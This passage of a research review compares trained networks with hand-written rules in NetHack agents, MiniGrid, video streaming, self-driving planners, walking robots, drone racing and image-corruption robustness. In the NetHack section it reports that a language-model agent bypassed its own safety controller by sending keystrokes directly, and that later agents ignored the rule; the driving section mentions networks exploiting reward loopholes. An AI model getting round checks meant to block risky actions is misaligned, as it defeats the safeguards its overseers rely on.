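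2. The same model studies the records of those games and edits its instructions, notes and Python programs.
3. The next agent starts with no memory of earlier conversations and inherits only these files.

Each of six models went through 40 rounds of this. The table compares average scores over the first three sets of games with those over the last five:

| Model | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 5,800 |
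| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 improved by a statistically significant amount. It wrote a controller that blocks risky actions, then mostly added safeguards after individual failures. One safeguard concerned prayer, which heals a NetHack character that is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. In an early game, the agent dug down to level 11 with a beginner's character, prayed by sending keystrokes directly, which bypassed the controller, and died with a score of 576. The controller would have blocked that prayer, so the model added a rule to pray only through the controller. In a later game, the agent waited until the controller allowed a prayer, was fully healed, and finished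 with 25,822 points. Later agents still sometimes ignored the rule and died while praying.

The model's strategy was to look for a digging tool and go down or, if it had none, to kill monsters for experience before descending. The second part closely resembles AutoAscend's plan. The model may not have discovered it independently, because the agent had an expert guide and AutoAscend's code is public.

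Writing more code did not guarantee better play. After ten rounds, Claude Opus 5 had three times as much code as Claude Opus 5.5 and about a fifth of its score. Errors in the code could also lower scores sharply. NetHack's text screen shows some open doors with the same symbol as a wall. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol's route planner never counted such a door as an exit, so the agent treated the level as sealed and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5's controller got stuck at the same door, but the model used the game's travel command to get past it and scored 15,718.

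GPT-5.6 Sol improved from almost 0% to 37% in chess against a computer opponent and from 40% to 78% in Hex, using programs it had written itself, but its NetHack scores fell. This may be partly because chess positions recur. After losing a game, GPT-5.6 Sol added one bad opening move to a list of moves to avoid, and the same position came up again two rounds later. Such an entry would be almost useless in a newly generated dungeon. The agents also got better feedback in chess, where a strong chess program assessed every move in the training games. Nothing comparable existed for NetHack, so the experiment can't separate the effect of randomness from that of poorer feedback.

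### Has any agent matched AutoAscend?

The average score gives the closest comparison, because Singh and colleagues used the NetHack Challenge's version of the game. Claude Opus 5.5's late average of 5,831 is about 58% of AutoAscend's 10,105. It is also nearly three times the average of the best network in 2021, a level that none of the other five models reached.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat AutoAscend's average in some rounds. From the tenth round onwards, its ten-game averages ranged from 3,518 to 16,689. But a few games can dominate such a small sample. In the tenth round, which averaged 9,015, the best three games made up 69% of the points. The late average covers 50 games, so it is more reliable, though still uncertain.

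The test conditions also differed, in some ways favoring Claude Opus 5.5 and in others AutoAscend. Singh and colleagues tested only Valkyries, the character type AutoAscend plays best, so AutoAscend would probably have scored more than 10,105 in their games. They also mention that levels in their games often repeated the layout of the previous one, and Claude Opus 5.5 used this pattern in its notes to guess where the stairs were. However, their agents had only two hours per game. In the tenth round, Claude Opus 5.5 took about 3,600 actions per game, while AutoAscend's median is about 28,000. With more time, Claude Opus 5.5 might have scored higher, or it might just have died later on the same level.

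There is no comparison of AutoAscend and PRO-LONG on BALROG's progress measure. Fox and colleagues compare PRO-LONG with other language-model agents, and converting AutoAscend's score into BALROG progress requires knowing the dungeon depth and experience level it reached in each game. AutoAscend still appears to be ahead on score, but a proper test would run both programs on the same new dungeons with the same character and time limit.

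### Programs written from the source code

In NetHack, the language model still makes decisions during play. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead gave GPT-6 Astra a game's source code and had it write a program to play the game. The model could test and revise the program, but the final version ran without the model and received the same observations as a trained network would.

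Four of the tests came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent normally sees only a 7 × 7 area. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key and unlock a door. In FourRooms, it looks for a goal in four connected rooms. It must avoid moving objects in Dynamic Obstacles and remember an object it saw earlier in Memory. Astra's programs succeeded every time in all four. They store what they have seen in ordinary variables, so they can keep a record of an object for as long as necessary without having to learn how.

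The trained networks did much worse. DQN never succeeded in DoorKey and averaged 22% in Memory. DQN isn't a strong baseline for tasks that depend on the past, but DreamerV3, a more capable method that learns its own model of the environment, also failed to reach 80% in Memory within 10 million steps. DreamerV3 did reach 80% in DoorKey after about 400,000 steps, while Astra needed fewer than 2,000 steps of testing.

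Then the researchers changed how much the programs could see. These are the success rates:

| Task | Normal 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view | Whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FourRooms | 100% | 1% | 11% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Memory | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The programs failed even when they received more information than before, so missing information can't be the main cause. They were written for one observation format and misread the new one. A person who wrote a program assuming that the square ahead is in row six would have made the same mistake. Astra then revised each program once, without running it in the new setting, and the success rates returned to between 99% and 100%.

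In related tests, agents actually lacked information because they could see only part of their surroundings. The tests used BabyAI, where agents follow instructions in similar grid worlds, and Astra wrote new programs for each view size. Even with a view of 3 × 3 squares, the programs succeeded in at least 91% of attempts on every task, but they often took longer. On one task, the average length of an attempt rose from 60 steps to 136 because the agent had to explore more and remember what it found.

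Revision was less reliable in the StarCraft battles from SMAC. In a battle of eight soldiers against nine, reducing the soldiers' sight range from 9 to 5 cut the program's win rate from 85% to 4%, and a revision lowered it to 2%. QMIX, a standard method for training networks to cooperate, won about 95% of battles at both ranges, so the soldiers still had enough information to win. The program's rules depended on details about nearby units that were no longer visible, and rereading the source code didn't reveal better rules.

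With normal vision, Astra's programs won at least 99% of games in the other three battles, while QMIX won 6% in one of them and none in another. This comparison exaggerates the programs' advantage, because QMIX trained for only about 2 million steps and the best algorithms were winning nearly every SMAC battle by 2022. Ellis and colleagues also showed that a fixed list of actions can often win in SMAC, so the programs' wins are weak evidence that they cope with hidden information.

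Astra scored 100% on all four MiniGrid tasks even without the source code, when it had only a description of the task and could test its programs. In FourRooms, it learned from the source code that each internal wall has exactly one opening, which reduced its program's average from 34 steps to 28. However, MiniGrid is public software, so Astra may have already known much of its code.

### What the contest now compares

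In 2021, hand-written NetHack programs encoded their developers' knowledge of the game, while networks used what they had learned by playing. A language model is a network that has also been trained on a great deal of what people have written about games. If it writes a controller that beats a network trained from scratch, the result is as much evidence for the value of that text as for the value of rules.

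Rules have also become much easier to change, because a developer can now ask a language model for a new version of a program instead of spending weeks repairing it. The classic objection to hand-written programs is that they break when the environment differs from what the programmer expected, as the MiniGrid programs did. When a program can be replaced this quickly, its robustness depends partly on whether anyone notices the failure and has time to fix it. In MiniGrid, the researchers knew that the view had changed and told the model. In NetHack, a wrong assumption about a door can end a game before anyone revises the code.

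Keeping the language model involved during play can help when a prepared program fails. GPT-5 got out of the vault this way, and Claude Opus 5.5 got past the door. However, the model has to detect that the program isn't working, and using it during play is slower and more expensive. It can also override a correct rule, as happened with the fatal prayers.

Trained networks keep a clearer advantage where good behaviour is hard to put into words. Zhang and colleagues also had Astra write controllers from recorded movements of simulated robots. For walking robots, these controllers averaged 60 on the benchmark's scale, against 81 for the best method that trains a network on the same records. For a robotic hand, they scored 17, compared with 35 for a network that simply copied the recorded movements.

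## Do networks or hand-written rules do better in streaming, driving and robotics?

Neither approach does better in all three fields. In a large trial of video streaming, a simple hand-written rule did about as well as a network trained in simulation, and the best system was a hand-designed controller that used a network's predictions. Hand-written planners led a major driving benchmark in 2023, but a network trained by self-play narrowly outscored them in 2025. In drone racing, trained networks have beaten both hand-designed controllers and champion pilots. None of these tasks has exact rules that a simulator could copy, as poker and NetHack do, so networks have to be trained on recordings or in an imperfect simulator.

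### A randomised trial of video streaming

A streaming service cuts each video into short chunks and compresses each chunk into several versions. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer. If the buffer runs out before the next chunk arrives, the picture freezes, or "stalls". For each chunk, an algorithm chooses between a larger file that looks better and a smaller one that arrives sooner, without knowing how fast the connection will be over the next few seconds.

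Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, compared five algorithms on Puffer, a free website they built at Stanford University to stream live television. The site assigned each session an algorithm at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main comparison, in 2019, covered 637,189 streams, or about 13 years of video.

- BBA, the simple rule, looks at how much video is in the buffer. The fuller the buffer, the larger the chunk it allows, and it picks the best-looking version within that limit.
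- MPC-HM uses model predictive control, a standard engineering method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It predicts the connection speed from the last five chunks.
- RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version of the same controller.
- Pensieve is a network that chooses chunks directly. Its training was reinforcement learning in simulation.
- Fugu uses the same controller as MPC-HM, but a network predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive.

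| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) | Variation in quality (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% margins of error on these figures range from ±13% to ±21%. BBA had better picture quality than Pensieve. Only Fugu consistently beat BBA on both stalls and quality. RobustMPC-HM stalled least but had the worst picture quality.

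The comparison was a little unfair to Pensieve, which optimized for a high data rate. Data rate is only a rough guide to picture quality, and the other four received the measured quality of every version of each chunk. A version of Pensieve with that information might have done better.

### Why training in simulation failed to transfer

Pensieve's developers had found that it beat BBA and both MPC controllers, mostly in tests that replayed recorded connection speeds. In a similar test environment, Yan and colleagues got a different ranking of the algorithms from the one they saw with real viewers. They also trained a version of Fugu's predictor in this environment instead of on data from Puffer. With real viewers, this version of Fugu did far worse than all the other algorithms. Since the design was the same, the training data must have caused the failure.

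A replayed recording leaves out much of what happens on a real connection, such as the effect of chunk size on speed and variations in delay and competing traffic. Only 4% of the streams had any stalls, so a small set of recordings may also contain few of these events, which matter most.

The recordings used to train Pensieve also covered a different range of speeds from Puffer's connections. To test whether this explained its results, the researchers retrained it on speeds recorded from Puffer sessions. It improved but still did significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. The remaining gap could come from the simulator, Pensieve's different goal or reinforcement learning itself.

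Pensieve could in principle have learned from real viewers, but reinforcement learning varies actions slightly and has to detect the resulting change in reward. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Fugu's network has a much easier task because it predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive, and the correct answer is known within seconds, whichever algorithm chose the chunk.

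Fugu's network also outputs a probability for each range of arrival times. The controller then maximises the expected value of

quality − |change in quality| − 100 × seconds stalled

Suppose the buffer contains three seconds of video. A large version of the next chunk has a quality of 17 and arrives in one second 95% of the time and in five seconds otherwise. Its average arrival time of 1.2 seconds would cause no stall, but the 5% chance of a two-second stall lowers the expected score by 0.05 × 2 × 100 = 10. Ignoring the penalty for changes in quality, the large version has an expected score of 7, while a smaller version with a quality of 15 that always arrives in time scores 15.

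Planning for a single future made Fugu worse, as it did MuZero. When Fugu predicted only one transmission time for each chunk of video, the proportion of time stalled was five times as high as with the full version. Replacing the network with a linear formula instead made it 2.5 times as high.

The researchers retrained Fugu's network every day in case the internet changed, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well. This is evidence of robustness, but all the video came from one server at one university, and a company with servers close to its viewers might get different results.

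### A driving planner with fifteen options

The nuPlan benchmark tests planners, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. Its scenarios last 15 seconds and come from 1,300 hours of real driving. The planner drives a simulated car and gets a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying clear of other vehicles. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the scenario's score to zero. A separate score measures how accurately the planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds.

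Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a hand-written planner called PDM-Closed. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a rule from 2000 that follows the middle of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s\* ÷ s)²]

Here v is the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the safety margin. People choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ, which is usually 4. With a = 1 m/s², a target speed of 15 m/s and a safety margin of 20 metres, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at about 0.55 m/s² when the gap is 40 metres and brakes at about 1 m/s² when it is 15 metres.

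PDM-Closed adds a short look-ahead search:

1. It predicts that every other road user will continue at the same speed in the same direction.
2. It creates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions: the middle of the lane and one metre to either side.
3. It simulates four seconds of driving along each path.
4. It scores the results for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and picks the best.
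5. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

The researchers compared it with other planners on 1,118 scenarios:

| Planner | Driving, traffic reacts | Driving, traffic replays the recording | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (network) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (network) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
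| Urban Driver (network) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| Copy of the human driver's path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Even the plain IDM drove better than the best network. The networks had learned to imitate recorded drivers, which made them good at forecasting. But when a network drives, small errors move the car into positions that the human driver was never in. The network then has to plan from those positions, and its errors accumulate. One of Dauner and colleagues' own networks had the best forecasting score, 86, but it could still gradually steer off the road.

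The 2023 nuPlan competition ranked entries by the average of the two driving scores and the forecasting score. The winner among 25 teams was an early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a network to PDM-Closed. The network doubled the forecasting score without changing how the car drove, because it corrects only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which is not used to steer the simulated car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the competition, concludes that learned planners needed their output processed further to drive well.

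However, PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes, because attempts often led to collisions. Its scoring in step 4 also closely resembles the benchmark's own formula, which probably helped it score well. The result is strong evidence against the imitation networks of the time, but weaker evidence that a few rules are enough for real driving.

### Learning to drive by self-play

Two years later, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving network at Apple without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, this network controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, up to 150 at a time. It earns rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and jerky driving. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with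 eight graphics processors.

The designers made this world unreliable. They added noise to what each car knew about its own state and to how it responded to the controls. During training, the network received only about half the usual information about lanes and road edges. Each driver had a different mix of rewards, so some were cautious and others were willing to run red lights, and no driver could see another's goals or style. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason. The designers excluded these faulty drivers' experience from the training data, so the network learned to cope with them without imitating them.

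The network has no memory and does no look-ahead search. It deals with other drivers' hidden intentions by reacting to their current positions and speeds and leaving room for mistakes.

On the nuPlan test with reactive traffic, the GIGAFLOW network scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. It also beat the best earlier systems on two other benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax, without training on their data. Its success on real maps is more impressive than its small lead on nuPlan, because the network was trained only on variations of eight synthetic maps, while the PDM planners had been designed around nuPlan.

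Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the network drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents in an easier version of their simulator. For this test, they removed the noise from the cars' movements, had the network make decisions more often, and set every driver to a cautious style. They compare the result with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, but those drivers face bad weather and share the road with strangers, while the simulated cars met only cautious cars driven by the same network.

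*CaRL* (2025) also trains driving networks by reinforcement learning and tests them on CARLA and nuPlan. It uses a simple reward, although earlier researchers had reported that simple rewards were not enough once other cars were moving. Choosing a reward can be as difficult as writing a driving rule. If each second of delay reduces the value of reaching the destination by 1%, waiting ten seconds at a red light loses about 10%, but waiting a minute loses about 45%, and running the light may earn more reward. GIGAFLOW avoided this by limiting red lights to ten seconds during training.

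In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar networks on a map of a real city but could not match GIGAFLOW on CARLA or Waymax. Their networks exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play therefore doesn't guarantee good driving, even when researchers follow a successful example.

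### How realistic are the driving tests?

All of these results come from simulation, and the benchmarks differ in how much sensor error and unpredictable behaviour they include:

| Benchmark | What the planner knows | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Positions and maps from real recordings, with some labelling errors | Cars follow IDM or replay the recording; pedestrians always replay it |
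| Waymax | Much the same as nuPlan | Cars follow recorded paths and adjust their speed with IDM |
| CARLA, as used for GIGAFLOW | Exact positions and a perfect map | Cars follow rules; some events are surprises, such as a pedestrian running into the road |

The nuPlan benchmark includes a little sensor noise by accident, whereas a real car has to deal with it continuously. Dauner and colleagues describe nuPlan as providing perfect perception, because the simulator gives the planner the recorded positions without adding errors. But software extracted those positions from real sensor data, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that some traffic lights are wrong and some obstacles appear at the last moment.

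The simulated traffic is also unrealistic. Replayed cars ignore the car under test and may drive straight into it, while the reactive cars on nuPlan never leave the middle of their lane. The GIGAFLOW network had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios. Its developers blame nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four on pedestrians who walked into the car, and two on other vehicles that ran red lights. They consider only five of the network's 187 collisions on Waymax to be both avoidable and its fault. These are the developers' own judgements, although they published videos of every case. If these judgements are right, the benchmarks can hardly measure further improvement.

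More recent work has begun to include perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a network that plans directly from sensor data. While the network drives in simulation, a GIGAFLOW teacher with access to the exact positions supplies the correct action at each moment. This is another case of training with extra information. On the HUGSIM benchmark, the network scored 14.6 points higher than one trained only to imitate recorded driving. In one example, it slowed behind a braking car and then steered around it. The imitation-trained network's data contained too few such situations for it to learn how to respond.

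### Legged robots and randomised simulation

A traditional controller for a walking robot calculates forces and footholds from equations for the robot's body and its contact with the ground. These equations work well on a firm floor, but on mud or loose stones the controller's estimates of a foot's grip, or even of where the ground is, may be wrong. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) instead trained a walking policy in simulation and tested it on a real four-legged robot, indoors and outdoors.

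A policy trained in a single simulator may depend on details that differ in reality, such as the exact friction of the floor. Randomised simulation reduces this risk by changing the friction, the robot's weight and other properties from one training episode to the next. The policy then has to do well on average across the variants.

Suppose the ground has good grip in 80% of episodes and is slippery in the rest. A fast gait earns 10 points on good ground but loses 30 on slippery ground, while a slow gait always earns 6. A robot that trains only on good ground learns the fast gait. Across both kinds of ground, the fast gait averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so a robot that cannot tell them apart should walk slowly. If it can detect slipping from its recent movements and change gait in time, it averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Randomisation therefore works best with some form of memory, because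 the ground's properties are now part of the hidden state. Jeen and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the weight of a simulated four-legged robot.

Adding errors to the simulated sensors has a similar purpose. A policy trained with a terrain map that is always right can learn to rely on it completely. When the map is sometimes wrong, relying on it makes the robot fall, so training favors checking the map against sensor readings from the legs.

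*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes a test in which a learned controller guided ANYmal, a four-legged robot, along a 2.2-kilometre trail on a Swiss mountain. The trail had wet rock, tree roots and slopes of up to 38%, and vegetation overhead sometimes caused large errors in the robot's terrain map. The robot completed the route without a failure in 78 minutes, stopping only for new batteries and to reattach a shoe. A hiking planner suggests 76 minutes for people. The test didn't show how a traditional controller would have done on the same trail.

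The two approaches can also be combined. *PACE* (2026) adds an explicit estimate of outside disturbances to a learned walking policy, so the robot can compensate for them.

### Racing at the limit

Racing cars and drones run close to the point where they lose control, so a small error in a model of the tyres or the air can cause a crash. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that reinforcement learning has overtaken model predictive control. A network was the first to achieve superhuman lap times in the racing game Gran Turismo. Two years later, a drone called Swift became the first autonomous system to outperform champion human pilots, using only its onboard sensors.

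*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) compares reinforcement learning with optimal control, which calculates the best actions from a mathematical model. The network trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the optimal controllers on a racing drone and also raced against three human pilots. The researchers attribute its advantage mainly to a better objective, rather than to better optimisation of the same one.

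Optimal control often splits the task between a planner, which calculates a fast path through the gates, and a controller, which keeps the drone as close to that path as possible. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the controller steers it back toward the original path, even if a different path to the next gate is now faster. A network trained with rewards for progress through the course isn't tied to a planned path, so it can take the faster one.

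The objective may not explain every case. Some model predictive controllers also maximise progress along the track, and *Race to Recovery* notes that the Gran Turismo network had much the same objective. The difference in that comparison was that the network was trained on the objective directly, without a planner. Better objectives are a convincing explanation for why networks beat controllers that follow a fixed path, but probably only part of why they beat those that also maximise progress.

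### When does each approach win?

A good simulator gives a network its clearest advantage. GIGAFLOW produces 42 years of driving experience per hour, whereas Puffer needed about two years of real viewing to detect a 15% difference between two algorithms. But speed doesn't help if the simulator leaves out something important, as when Fugu failed after training on replayed connections. The motion of a car or drone follows fairly well-known physics, and designers can randomise the parts they are unsure about. This is much harder for the internet, because researchers don't know all the ways connections can go wrong.

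When no good simulator exists, recordings from the place where the system will operate are enough to train a predictor like Fugu's, which only has to forecast what happens after a given action. They are less useful for teaching a network to act by imitation, because they contain few examples of how to recover from the mistakes the network makes.

Hand-written rules do well when the right decision depends mostly on a few quantities. BBA needs only the amount of video in the buffer, which reflects how the connection has performed recently. IDM needs little more than the lane, the speed and the gap ahead. PDM-Closed still scored 86 with reactive traffic when the researchers removed its predictions of how other road users would move. Rules are at a disadvantage when nobody can write down the relevant quantities, as with the grip of a wet tree root.

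A system's objective also affects its results. The imitation networks on nuPlan were trained to imitate human drivers, while PDM-Closed and the GIGAFLOW network were designed to make safe progress. Part of the apparent difference between rules and networks therefore comes from their different objectives.

Other people may be the hardest part of real roads to simulate. According to *TerraZero* (2026), GIGAFLOW used only synthetic maps and gave all road users the same kind of movement. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians with separate dynamics and rewards. But more realistic movement doesn't guarantee human-like decisions. According to *SPACeR* (2025), a driver trained by self-play may behave in ways that people don't expect and can't coordinate with safely. *SPACeR* therefore adds a reward for resembling human driving, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a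 pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of recorded driving.

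## How well do networks withstand random noise in inputs and training data?

Networks withstand random noise well when they were trained on similar noise, and often poorly otherwise. Standard image networks of the 2010s did worse than people on noisy photographs, but by 2025 the best networks had overtaken people on several kinds of distortion. Random errors in training labels do surprisingly little damage if the data set is large enough.

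### Measuring robustness with ImageNet-C

A common corruption is a disturbance not designed to fool the network, such as camera noise in poor light, a blurred lens, snow or heavy file compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a standard test called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of object. They discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how a network copes with corruptions it hasn't seen.

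Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of photographs that a network gets wrong for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) ÷ Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Both sums run over the five severities. The average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet has an mCE of 100, and lower is better.

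A network can lower its mCE just by being better at recognising clean photographs. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error from 44% to 80%, and raises a newer network's error from 24% to 64%. The newer network has a corruption error of 64 ÷ 80, or 80%, which looks like progress. But fog added 40 percentage points to its error and only 36 to AlexNet's. The relative mCE compares these increases:

| Network | Error on clean photographs | mCE | Relative mCE |
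|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. The larger networks in the last two rows improved on both measures. When Hendrycks and Dietterich gradually rescaled photographs, a smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its answer between nearly identical neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

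More recent scores are hard to compare. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that modern vision models' average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed close to or above 60%, with little decline as the corruptions got stronger. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of only 25.7% for CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from images and their captions. CLIP scored 55.0% when only the brightness changed and 13.0% with Gaussian noise, which looks like the grain in a photograph taken in the dark. These results don't necessarily conflict, because accuracy depends on the size of the model, the severity of the corruption and whether the model had extra training on ImageNet.

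*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the method to 49 corruptions and to models that answer questions about images. The most robust model on one of its two question sets, Qwen3-VL-30B, had an mCE of 62.9. This score cannot be compared with ResNeXt-101's 62.2 to judge which network is more robust, because the reference model and the task are different.

### People and networks on noisy images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared three well-known networks with people in a laboratory. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a patterned mask that limited further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers collected 82,880 answers across twelve kinds of distortion and gave the networks the same task.

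The networks did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People were more robust to all the other distortions, and much more robust to random noise, blur and rotation. The networks' mistakes were also concentrated in certain categories. As the noise increased, one network labelled nearly everything a bottle, while people continued to spread their answers over the 16 categories.

The researchers then trained a new network on each type of image distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, so neither the architecture nor the training method prevented networks from coping with noise. But this robustness usually didn't carry over to other distortions, even between two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels completely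 black or white. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other.

Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. One network trained on eight kinds of image, including images with salt-and-pepper noise, and became accurate on all of them. But it scored between 11% and 14% on uniform noise, which it hadn't trained on. A second network, trained without salt-and-pepper noise, scored in the same range on that noise. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained specifically for the noise being tested scored above 70%.

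The evidence about people in this last comparison is weaker because the researchers had no formal human results for salt-and-pepper noise. They compared the two kinds of noise only informally and expected people to do about equally well on both.

### Why robustness depends on the training data

If the same dog appears in the training images with and without grain, the network makes fewer errors by ignoring the grain. Training does not push it to ignore disturbances that are absent from those images.

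Different kinds of noise can also require different calculations to ignore them. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels should all have a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If uniform noise changes each pixel by up to 0.3, averaging the nine cuts the typical error to a third. If salt-and-pepper noise turns three of them white, the average is (6 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.67, well above the correct 0.5. Discarding pure black and white pixels leaves only pixels at exactly 0.5, but it does nothing against uniform noise, which leaves all nine pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. A real network's calculations are more complicated, but it can also learn a method that works for only one kind of noise.

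Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reliably helps with the alterations that the designers chose and sometimes with others. *AR2* (2025) presents a method that repairs a network for one corruption at a time. It reports that these repairs maintained or improved robustness to the other ImageNet-C corruptions in 138 of 210 cases and reduced it in the other 72. The repairs also slightly raised the error rate on clean photographs, from 22.4% to 24.5%.

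Some augmentation methods appear more general than they are. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found several methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their alterations resembled the benchmark's corruptions.

### What larger data sets added

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 data sets, which included noise, blur, sketches and silhouettes. The best models had caught up with or overtaken people on most of the data sets, though people again saw each image for only a fifth of a second.

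The number of training images made the biggest difference. Networks similar to the standard ones, but trained on between 14 million and 940 million images instead of about 1 million, were much more robust. They even outperformed vision transformers, a newer design, trained on only 1 million images. The best vision transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded people's average accuracy.

Augmentation also explained why SimCLR, a group of networks that learned without labels, did unusually well on uniform noise and low contrast. The researchers trained ordinary networks, with labels, on images altered in the same way. These networks were just as robust, so the robustness came from the alterations rather than from learning without labels. SimCLR's alterations were cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur, but not uniform noise. Augmentation can therefore protect against a disturbance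 it doesn't include, but the failures from 2018 show that designers can't count on this. Training against worst-case perturbations, for example, made networks more vulnerable to random degradation.

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) similarly summarises later work as showing that training on specific corruptions does not generalise to new ones, but that starting from a model pretrained on a very large data set can substantially improve robustness.

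A larger data set could help by teaching a network more general features of objects, or by containing the test's corruptions. Li and colleagues found photographs with noise, blur, fog and compression artefacts in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how a model trained on LAION handles unfamiliar corruptions.

### A test with unfamiliar distortions

Li and colleagues therefore designed LAION-C, which uses six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another pastes small patches of other photographs over it. They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for two and a half seconds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five levels of intensity. EVA-G had the highest overall score of the vision models, and GPT-4o was a leading multimodal language model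 in 2024.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Digital glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Overlapping shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Pasted patches | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

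A version of ResNet-50 averaged only 19.9%, so earlier exposure to the test's corruptions does not fully explain the improvement since the 2010s. But EVA-G's lead over the best person comes entirely from the last three distortions, and the overall average depends on which distortions the designers chose and how strong they made them. At the highest intensity, the shapes and patches cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then guess from what remains of the background, which works for a boat on water but could fail for one on a trailer.

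The amount of data doesn't fully explain the scores either. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on 2 billion LAION images averaged 36.4%, while another trained only on ImageNet's larger edition, with about 14 million images, averaged 47.1%. This shows that a huge data set doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that more data was harmful, because the two models also differed in other ways, such as how finely they divided the image.

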